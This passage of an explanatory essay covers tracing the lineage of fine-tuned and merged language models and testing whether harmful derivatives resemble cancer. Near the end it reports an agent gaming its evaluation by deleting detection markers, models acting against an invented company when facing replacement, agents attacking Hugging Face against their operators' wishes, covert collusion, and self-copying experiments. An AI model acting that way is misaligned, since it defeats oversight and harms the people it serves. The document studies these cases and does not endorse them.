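The team found that 128 texts with 32 attempts at each gave a good balance of cost and precision. A standard algorithm then joins the closest models into a tree. For five models in the Mistral family, the tree was exactly right when the texts came from mathematics. With computer code, the branches were still right, but the algorithm put the root in the wrong place. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the algorithm mostly grouped models into the correct families.

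The trees don't show descent as a biologist would expect, because the algorithm places every model at the tip of a branch, even models that are the parents of others in the tree. Similar training data can also make models look related. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models ended up near each other, probably because their developers trained them on versions of the same collection of web pages. Models behind chat services are harder to compare because the services add hidden text around the user's input, so two models given the same input may not be continuing the same text.

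*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers which model descends from which without access to the weights. The method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text, which some online services reveal. For example, Alder-Clinic should assign higher probabilities than Alder to the appointment conversations in its training data. If someone makes a legal assistant from Alder-Clinic, the new model should keep most of that advantage and gain another on legal text. This pattern shows which model came first, because Alder-Clinic could not have inherited the later legal training.

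In 25 family trees, the method identified the right parent 74 percent of the time when the team had the original training examples, compared with 13 to 17 percent for random guessing. But each tree contained only seven or nine models, and the team had complete lists of the fine-tuning tasks and the models in the tree. A real investigator would rarely have either list, and a missing generation could make a grandparent look like a parent.

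### Testing a claim of descent

An investigator who wants to know whether a suspect model derives from one possible parent doesn't need to reconstruct a whole tree. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares how often the suspect's answers match the possible parent's with how often they match those of unrelated control models. Suppose the suspect chooses the same next word as Alder, the possible parent, 62 percent of the time, and the same next word as each of ten unrelated models between 40 and 48 percent of the time. If the differences are too large to be chance, the investigator concludes that the suspect derives from Alder. But shared training data could produce the same result if Alder and the suspect both specialise in medicine and none of the controls do.

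*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents tests of whether two models started from separate sets of random numbers, based on their weights. The first version creates artificial copies of one model that would be just as likely as the original if the two models were independent. In that case, the original would have a 1 in 100 chance of being more similar to the other model than all of 99 such copies. Among 210 pairs made from 21 open models, the tests correctly identified every pair that wasn't independent. A second version also works when someone has disguised the weights, but its probabilities aren't exact. Neither version shows which model is the parent, or whether both descend from a third.

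False alarms become a problem when investigators search widely. A test that wrongly matches a suspect to 1 percent of unrelated models would produce about 15 false matches if they compared the suspect with 1,500 possible parents. Picking the single best match doesn't help if the true parent is absent from the list. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises both practices and proposes rules with a statistical guarantee. Other recent methods look for finer patterns. *Stemma* (2026) tests whether a suspect has inherited the boundaries where its parent switches from one kind of response to another. *TokenPrint* (2026) needs only 250 runs of each model, and its results are meant as leads to investigate further, which seems the right use for any measure of general similarity.

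### Family resemblance among 1.86 million models

The largest study of inheritance among models, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), used the declared links. It covered 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the same snapshot that Cebrian later used to study founder effects. It treated each model's listed licence, languages, task and other labels as the model's DNA and measured how much two models' labels had in common. Separately, it compared the text of model cards.

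Related models were more alike than random pairs, as expected, but two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If their changes had been random and independent, each would have been closer to the parent than to the other. For example, if each fine-tune kept 90 percent of the parent's traits, the two would typically share only about 81 percent. The fine-tunes must therefore have tended to change in the same ways.

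Licences show one such trend. About 15 percent of 320,065 recorded descendants had a different licence from their parent. Most changes were from licences that restrict use, such as those for Google's Gemma and many of Meta's Llama models, to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0. When the 20 most common licences are ranked in a single order, 84 percent of the changes go in the same direction. Some changes may break the parent's terms, since Gemma's licence requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on the same agreement. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. Some developers might also choose a familiar licence without reading the parent's.

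The study measured labels and descriptions, not weights, which matters for the finding about siblings because software writes much of this text. About 30 percent of derivatives had a card containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", and two people who use the same training program may get nearly identical cards for very different models. Siblings can show the more familiar pattern in their weights. When Horwitz's team fine-tuned one vision model three times with different random choices, the three resulting models were farther from one another than from their parent. The later study notes exceptions among models trained with almost the same settings.

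Laufer and colleagues also left adapters, compressed copies and merges out of the similarity analysis. They had to exclude merges because they wanted each model to have only one parent.

### Why merges break family trees

Imagine a graph in which each axis is a direction in which training can move Alder's weights. Alder is at (0, 0), one fine-tune is at (4, 0) and another is at (0, 3). The two fine-tunes are 5 units apart. Averaging their weights gives a merge at (2, 1.5), and its distance from Alder is

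√(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5

The merge is also exactly 2.5 from each fine-tune, so the distances don't show which models it came from. Linking both fine-tunes to Alder and the merge to any one of the three gives a tree with a total length of 9.5, while linking all three to the merge gives 7.5. An algorithm that looks for the shortest tree would therefore choose the second, which, with Alder as the root, wrongly makes the merge the parent of the two fine-tunes that produced it.

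The right angle in this example is realistic because, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, separate fine-tunes of one base model tend to move in nearly perpendicular directions. Upload dates could show that the merge came last, but a tree cannot show that the merged model has two parents.

Biologists have the same problem with hybrids. Bread wheat, for example, carries sets of chromosomes from three ancestral grasses. Bacteria also pass genes to unrelated neighbours, including genes for antibiotic resistance, so one gene may have a different history from the rest of the cell. The ancestry of tumours is closer to a true tree, but there are exceptions. A contagious cancer of dogs has several times taken in mitochondria, which have their own DNA, from the animals it infected.

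Network methods allow lines of descent to join as well as split. One approach builds a separate tree for each gene. If some genes place a plant beside one species and others place it beside another, the program searches for the network with the fewest joins that contains both trees. Genes can also disagree without hybridization, because related species can inherit different versions of a gene from a varied ancestral population. Biologists therefore check whether one conflicting pattern occurs more often than expected by chance.

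A similar method could work for a merge that takes its early layers from one model and its late layers from another, since trees for the two sets of layers would disagree. It would not work for a simple average, in which every layer is a mixture. For that case, Bin Adil and Aamir solve for the proportions. In the example above, they would look for a and b such that

(2, 1.5) = a × (4, 0) + b × (0, 3)

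The answer is 0.5 for each. For one real merge with a published recipe, the method recovered the proportions to within 0.011. It works only if all the parents are among its candidates, and it can't reliably estimate the separate shares of two parents that are nearly alike. An ordinary fine-tune can look slightly like a merge, because adding a second parent to the calculation always improves the fit a little. The tool therefore reports a merge only when the second parent improves the fit substantially, and it may miss merges that were later fine-tuned.

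The easier solution in Horwitz's 2025 method is to take a merged model's parents from the list on its model card. Popular merging programs write this list automatically, but the method can't find parents that someone has removed from it. Laufer and colleagues expect that nearly all models on Hugging Face could join into a single family if merging becomes common enough.

### What ancestry can establish

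Family records are most useful when somebody finds a fault in a widely copied model. If a researcher discovered a jailbreak that works on Alder, a family tree would show which models to test first. According to work that Ogawa and colleagues cite, attack prompts designed for a base model tend to work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models do. The tree would also show how far the fault might reach, since for half of the models with recorded descendants, the descendants together have more downloads than the model itself.

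A tree can also help locate the origin of a fault. Suppose Alder behaves well but three of its derivatives leak patients' names. If all three come from Alder-Clinic, that model is the first place to look. If their most recent common ancestor is Alder, their makers may have introduced the fault separately, perhaps by using the same training data. Each model still needs testing, because later training can remove an inherited fault or create a new one.

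Researchers could use the same records to count how many safety-stripped models inherited the change from one popular ancestor, and so estimate how much of the total may be due to a founder effect.

Establishing descent answers only the first question in the four-part test. A booking assistant and a malware-writing tool could both come from Alder and be equally distant from it, because distance measures how much the weights have changed, regardless of what the change does. Comparing weights can't distinguish two agents that run the same file. If one has learned to waive fees and the other hasn't, the difference is in their notes, and only a record of who copied which notes could show where the habit began.

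## Where the comparison with cancer fails

A family tree can show that a variant descends from Alder, but not that it exists in anything like a body. This difference and several others apply to every kind of variant, and each rules out a conclusion that someone might otherwise draw from cancer biology.

### What counts as the body

Suppose someone removes Alder's safety training and publishes the result as Alder-Free. Several thousand people download it, and some use it to write scam emails. Whether Alder-Free resembles a cancer depends on which larger system we treat as the body.

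One candidate is the developer's fleet, meaning all instances of Alder on the developer's servers. Another is the family of models descended from Alder, which share its name and run on the same software. The third is society as a whole.

| Candidate body | Does Alder-Free belong to it and draw on it? | Does Alder-Free harm it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's fleet | No, it runs elsewhere | No | Not cancer-like |
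| The family of Alder models | Yes, it uses the name and compatible software | Only if a scandal drives users away | Undecided |
| Society | It draws on electricity and computers, but belongs only as any tool does | Yes, through the scams | Harmful, but not cancer-like |

The weights are the same in every row. If a customer uploaded them to the developer's servers as a fine-tune, the first row would change too, because Alder-Free would then be part of the fleet.

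Evolutionary biology has a stricter test for what counts as a body. Rainey (2023) argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that natural selection acts on collectives as units only if they vary, reproduce and leave offspring that resemble them. Honeybee colonies qualify because they produce new colonies. Human societies don't qualify; one may expand and replace another, but Rainey compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain.

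In a later essay, *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) adds that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce, so a developer's fleet would fail the test as well. He describes today's language models as changing through "persistence without descent", because developers keep retraining and updating them. That description fits a developer's own series of versions better than it fits open-weight derivatives, which do branch. But a derivative joins the Alder family rather than starting a new one.

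People can impose selection on collectives that would not otherwise undergo it. Rainey describes an experiment with 60 small communities of bacteria, each a mixture of red and green cells. Every 48 hours, the experimenters kept 30 communities and used two samples from each to start 60 new ones. Green cells grow faster, and when the experimenters chose which communities to keep at random, green had taken over after 35 rounds. When they kept the most evenly mixed communities, the mixtures persisted. A cloud company could similarly run 60 copies of a booking service, each with its own fleet of models, and every month delete the worst 30 and duplicate the rest. A variant that took too much computing time would then tend to disappear along with its fleet.

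A system doesn't have to reproduce to be vulnerable. Mules are almost always sterile, yet they get tumours. But a mule inherits defences that selection shaped over many generations of horses and donkeys. In *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*, Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues (2025) argue that cancer removed susceptible animals before they could reproduce much, which favoured better tumour suppression. Fleets and model families have no comparable history, so they may not already have defences suited to the variants that arise within them.

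### Changes made on purpose

Mutations arise whether or not they would help the cell, while people usually change a model to get a particular result. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculate how much difference directing changes in this way could make.

In their model, each individual chooses between two actions, and the environment determines which one succeeds. Individuals who choose wrongly leave no offspring. If action A succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest when a share p of its members choose A. If a share f choose it instead, the growth lost per generation, measured on a logarithmic scale, is

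p × ln(p / f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

Lo and Zhao suppose that p changes from 0.4 to 0.6. A lineage still suited to the old conditions then loses 0.081, or roughly 8 percent, of its growth per generation. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that is ideal for the new conditions. The table gives the average time until the population's loss falls to 1 percent of its initial size.

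| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Darwinian: behaviour is fixed, so the rare suited lineage has to outgrow the rest | 145 |
| Lamarckian: the others also close a tenth of their remaining gap each generation, and their offspring inherit the improvement | 22 |
| Agent-directed: before learning, they also try one variant that closes up to half of the gap | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, keeping the best of ten variants | 3.9 |

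Lo and Zhao chose these rates for illustration, and in this version every variant moves in the right direction. They also left out mutation, so their Darwinian population could never adapt unless some members started with the right behaviour. The figures therefore don't estimate how much faster models evolve than tumours, but they show why cancer's slow pace is a poor guide to how fast AI variants can develop. The people who make those variants don't have to wait for a rare accident.

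Deliberate change can also go wrong faster. When Lo and Zhao gave the search a mistaken target, trying more variants brought agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their scores kept improving. They cite a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluation used to detect fabricated tool use.

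In the model, natural selection eventually corrects such errors because the lineage with the right behaviour outgrows the other. Small errors take longer to correct than large ones. If the search aimed for 0.55 instead of 0.6, the better lineage would gain only about 0.5 percent per generation.

People can also combine traits from separate AI models by merging the models. Laplane and colleagues note that tumour cells are thought to exchange few or no genes, although some may fuse or pass material through thin tubes, so useful mutations in separate clones usually stay apart. If each of two traits arises independently in one model derivative in a thousand, only one in a million would have both by chance, but a single merge could combine them. The rarity of each trait is therefore weak evidence that the combination will be rare.

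### Copies that take nothing from the parent

Tumour cells compete with their neighbours for space, nutrients and oxygen, whereas downloading Alder leaves the original file unchanged. Running the copy takes processors and electricity, which usually belong to the person who downloaded it. A tumour's size roughly indicates how much it takes from the body, but the number of copies of a derivative is a very poor measure of damage to its parent.

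Selection can still occur without this competition. Laplane and colleagues point out that metastases that seed more new growths will become more common even if they take nothing from the others. Suppose two derivatives start with 100 copies each. Each month, one doubles and the other grows by half. After five months there are 3,200 copies of the first and about 760 of the second. The first then makes up 81 percent of all copies, although the second never lost any.

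A rising share therefore doesn't mean that one model is crowding out another, as it would if both depended on something scarce, such as paying customers. A surgery that installs one booking assistant will probably cancel its subscription to another, but this only reduces the income of the rejected model's developer and doesn't change the model's file.

### Restoring an earlier version

Fine-tuning usually produces a new file and leaves the old one intact, so a developer who finds a fault can reinstall the earlier version. Damage therefore need not accumulate in a model as it does in ageing tissue, which normally has no saved copy to restore.

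Doctors can do something similar for one tissue, the bone marrow. For some blood cancers, they freeze some of the patient's own blood stem cells, destroy the marrow with strong chemotherapy, then return the stored cells. These cells still have the mutations they had when collected, and a few may be cancerous, so the treatment can bring back an old fault, as restarting a faulty agent can.

Restoration works only on systems that the operator controls. It can replace a faulty fine-tune on the developer's servers or reset an agent that has drifted, but it can't undo the theft of passwords or regain the trust of users who have left. It also does nothing about Alder-Free, because Alder itself was never damaged.

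### Variants that outlive their parent

A cancer's survival is generally limited by its host's lifespan, according to *Genome Sequencing and Analysis of the Tasmanian Devil and Its Transmissible Cancer*, so a tumour that kills its host also destroys itself. If Alder's developer withdraws Alder, however, every downloaded copy of Alder-Free keeps working. A harmful derivative can therefore survive even if it ruins its parent model.

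A few cancers also escape this limit by spreading to new hosts. One began in a dog or wolf thousands of years ago. Dogs pass its living cells to one another, mostly when they mate, and according to *The role of MHC genes in contagious cancer*, it has spread around the world and split into several genetic subtypes. Tasmanian devils pass on facial tumours by biting. *Open questions* reports that two such tumours have arisen separately, and the earlier one threatens the devils with extinction. Clams and other shellfish can pick up cancer cells from seawater, and one shellfish cancer has crossed into another species.

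Cancers that spread from one individual to another seem to be rare. Storfer, Hohenlohe and colleagues (2018), in *The devil is in the details*, mention only a few cases in people, spread through organ transplants or from mother to fetus.

Open-weight derivatives persist more like contagious cancers than like ordinary tumours. Both the derivatives and contagious cancers can outlive the model or individual they came from and spread among hosts unconnected to it. *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease* describes these cancers as asexual parasites, and Rainey's 2026 essay treats them as evolving populations in their own right.

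Contagious cancers and Alder-Free are less alike in the harm they do. A contagious cancer feeds on the animal it enters and has to survive that animal's immune system. People install Alder-Free because they want it, and it generally does what they ask. Any harm falls mostly on someone else, such as the person who receives a scam email.

These cancers also expose a weakness in the four-part test, which requires a variant to harm a larger system that it belongs to and draws on. When the dog tumour enters a second dog, it draws on a body it never belonged to, so the same cells would pass the test in the first dog but fail it in the second. Dropping the "belongs to" requirement would fix this. The test would then also cover a derivative with hidden code that steals its users' passwords, provided that the code helped it spread. Alder-Free would still fail as long as it didn't harm the people or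 machines that ran it.

The Cape honeybee is an example in which a colony takes the place of the body. Since 1990, the descendants of a single worker have been invading colonies of a neighbouring subspecies in South Africa. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* puts the losses at thousands of colonies a year across about 275,000 square kilometres. The invaders produce daughters without mating, and according to *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*, those that lay eggs don't gather food. The colony loses its queen and dwindles, and the invaders' offspring move on to other nests.

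Both studies call the invaders social parasites, while the ecology review *Cancer* describes the same outbreak as a highly contagious "social cancer". The closest AI equivalent would be an agent that entered one firm's service, used its computers to start copies of itself, did none of the firm's work and then moved to another firm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 drew in other agents but weren't known to copy themselves, which is the main way the bees spread.

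### Whether machine parts have agendas of their own

Moreddu and Levin (2025), in *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence*, argue that computers can't yet have anything like cancer because their parts are passive, with "no significant agendas of their own". This claim would rule out the whole comparison. They still hope to borrow tactics from tumours to build more resilient computers, for example by moving tasks to other machines when a server fails.

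In their account, healthy cells exchange electrical and chemical signals that keep them working towards a common goal, such as maintaining the shape of an organ. A cancer cell disconnects from this network, returns to the goals of its single-celled ancestors, and then treats the rest of the body as its surroundings.

They seem to be right about a single model, because one number in Alder's file can't pursue anything at the expense of the others. But the parts of a fleet are agents that choose actions, and they can act against the system they serve. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarises tests that Anthropic published in June 2025. The tests showed that models could act against an invented company's interests when they had access to emails from which they could learn that another AI would replace them or that the company had changed its goals. Conflict can also arise among agents that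 start with the same objective. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a study in which private communication could lead cooperating agents to pursue conflicting goals, even though nobody had told them to collude. The group then performed worse.

Anthropic's scenarios were staged, and a model may behave differently in ordinary work. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't following a script, and they acted against the wishes of the company running them. So some machine parts are not passive in the way Moreddu and Levin describe.

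Their conclusion may still hold, but for a different reason. Most agents, unlike cells, can't copy themselves without help. Cancer-like growth requires both a conflict with the larger system and a way to multiply, and so far the evidence for conflict is much stronger. The experiments in which models copied themselves to other machines suggest this may change.

### Feral animals, parasites and software forks

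Other comparisons lead to different predictions about the same variants.

| Comparison | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | The variant grows by using the parent's system and declines when cut off from it | It spreads just as well without that system |
| Feral animals | Variants keep reproducing after people stop looking after them | They stop spreading when nobody copies them |
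| Parasites | Spread depends on contact between hosts and on the hosts' defences | Hosts look for the variant and benefit from it |
| Software forks | Variants appear when people dislike the original and last while someone maintains them | They spread without anyone choosing them |

A software fork begins when someone copies a program's public source code and develops it separately. In 2010, for example, developers worried about Oracle's control of the office program OpenOffice started LibreOffice. Alder-Free fits this pattern well, because its maker disliked Alder's refusals and other people chose to download the alternative. If the comparison holds, Alder-Free will lose most of its users when a better open model appears, unless somebody removes that model's refusals too. Researchers could test this with download records.

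Comparing fine-tuned models to software forks may make hidden faults seem easier to find than they are. Programmers can read a fork's changes line by line, and often copy a repair from one version to another, but nobody can read a fine-tuned model's altered weights in the same way.

The feral comparison is weaker for now because people do most of the copying. Even the biologists and philosophers who disagree over whether open models are bred or evolving in the wild accept this. Alder-Free looks feral because it has lost a restraint that its developer trained into it, but somebody removed that restraint on purpose.

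Parasites are a better comparison than cancer for variants that deceive the people who run them. The *Fifth International Biannual Evolution and Ecology of Cancer Conference* report summarises a talk by Beata Ujvari, who argued that treating contagious cancers as parasites can help predict how they spread and which species are at risk. An investigator studying a derivative with hidden malicious code could similarly trace which programs downloaded it and which of them lacked checks, because contact would matter more than ancestry.

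### The objection to the word "cancer"

Cancer is harmful by definition, and doctors usually try to remove or destroy it. Calling Alder-Free a cancer therefore suggests eliminating it before anyone has measured its harm, even though some people have good reasons to use such models. The word also obscures who is harmed, since a derivative that takes customers from Alder's developer might benefit everyone else.

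A similar argument arose in 2001, when Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, called Linux "a cancer" because its licence requires people who distribute modified versions to share their code. Linux's supporters saw that rule as a way to protect cooperation. Microsoft later contributed code to Linux and came to rely on it heavily in its cloud service.

The four-part test partly answers the objection by requiring evidence of harm, but a warning that a model "may be cancer-like" could still damage its reputation before anyone has that evidence. It would be fairer to report which of the four conditions a variant meets and which nobody has yet tested.
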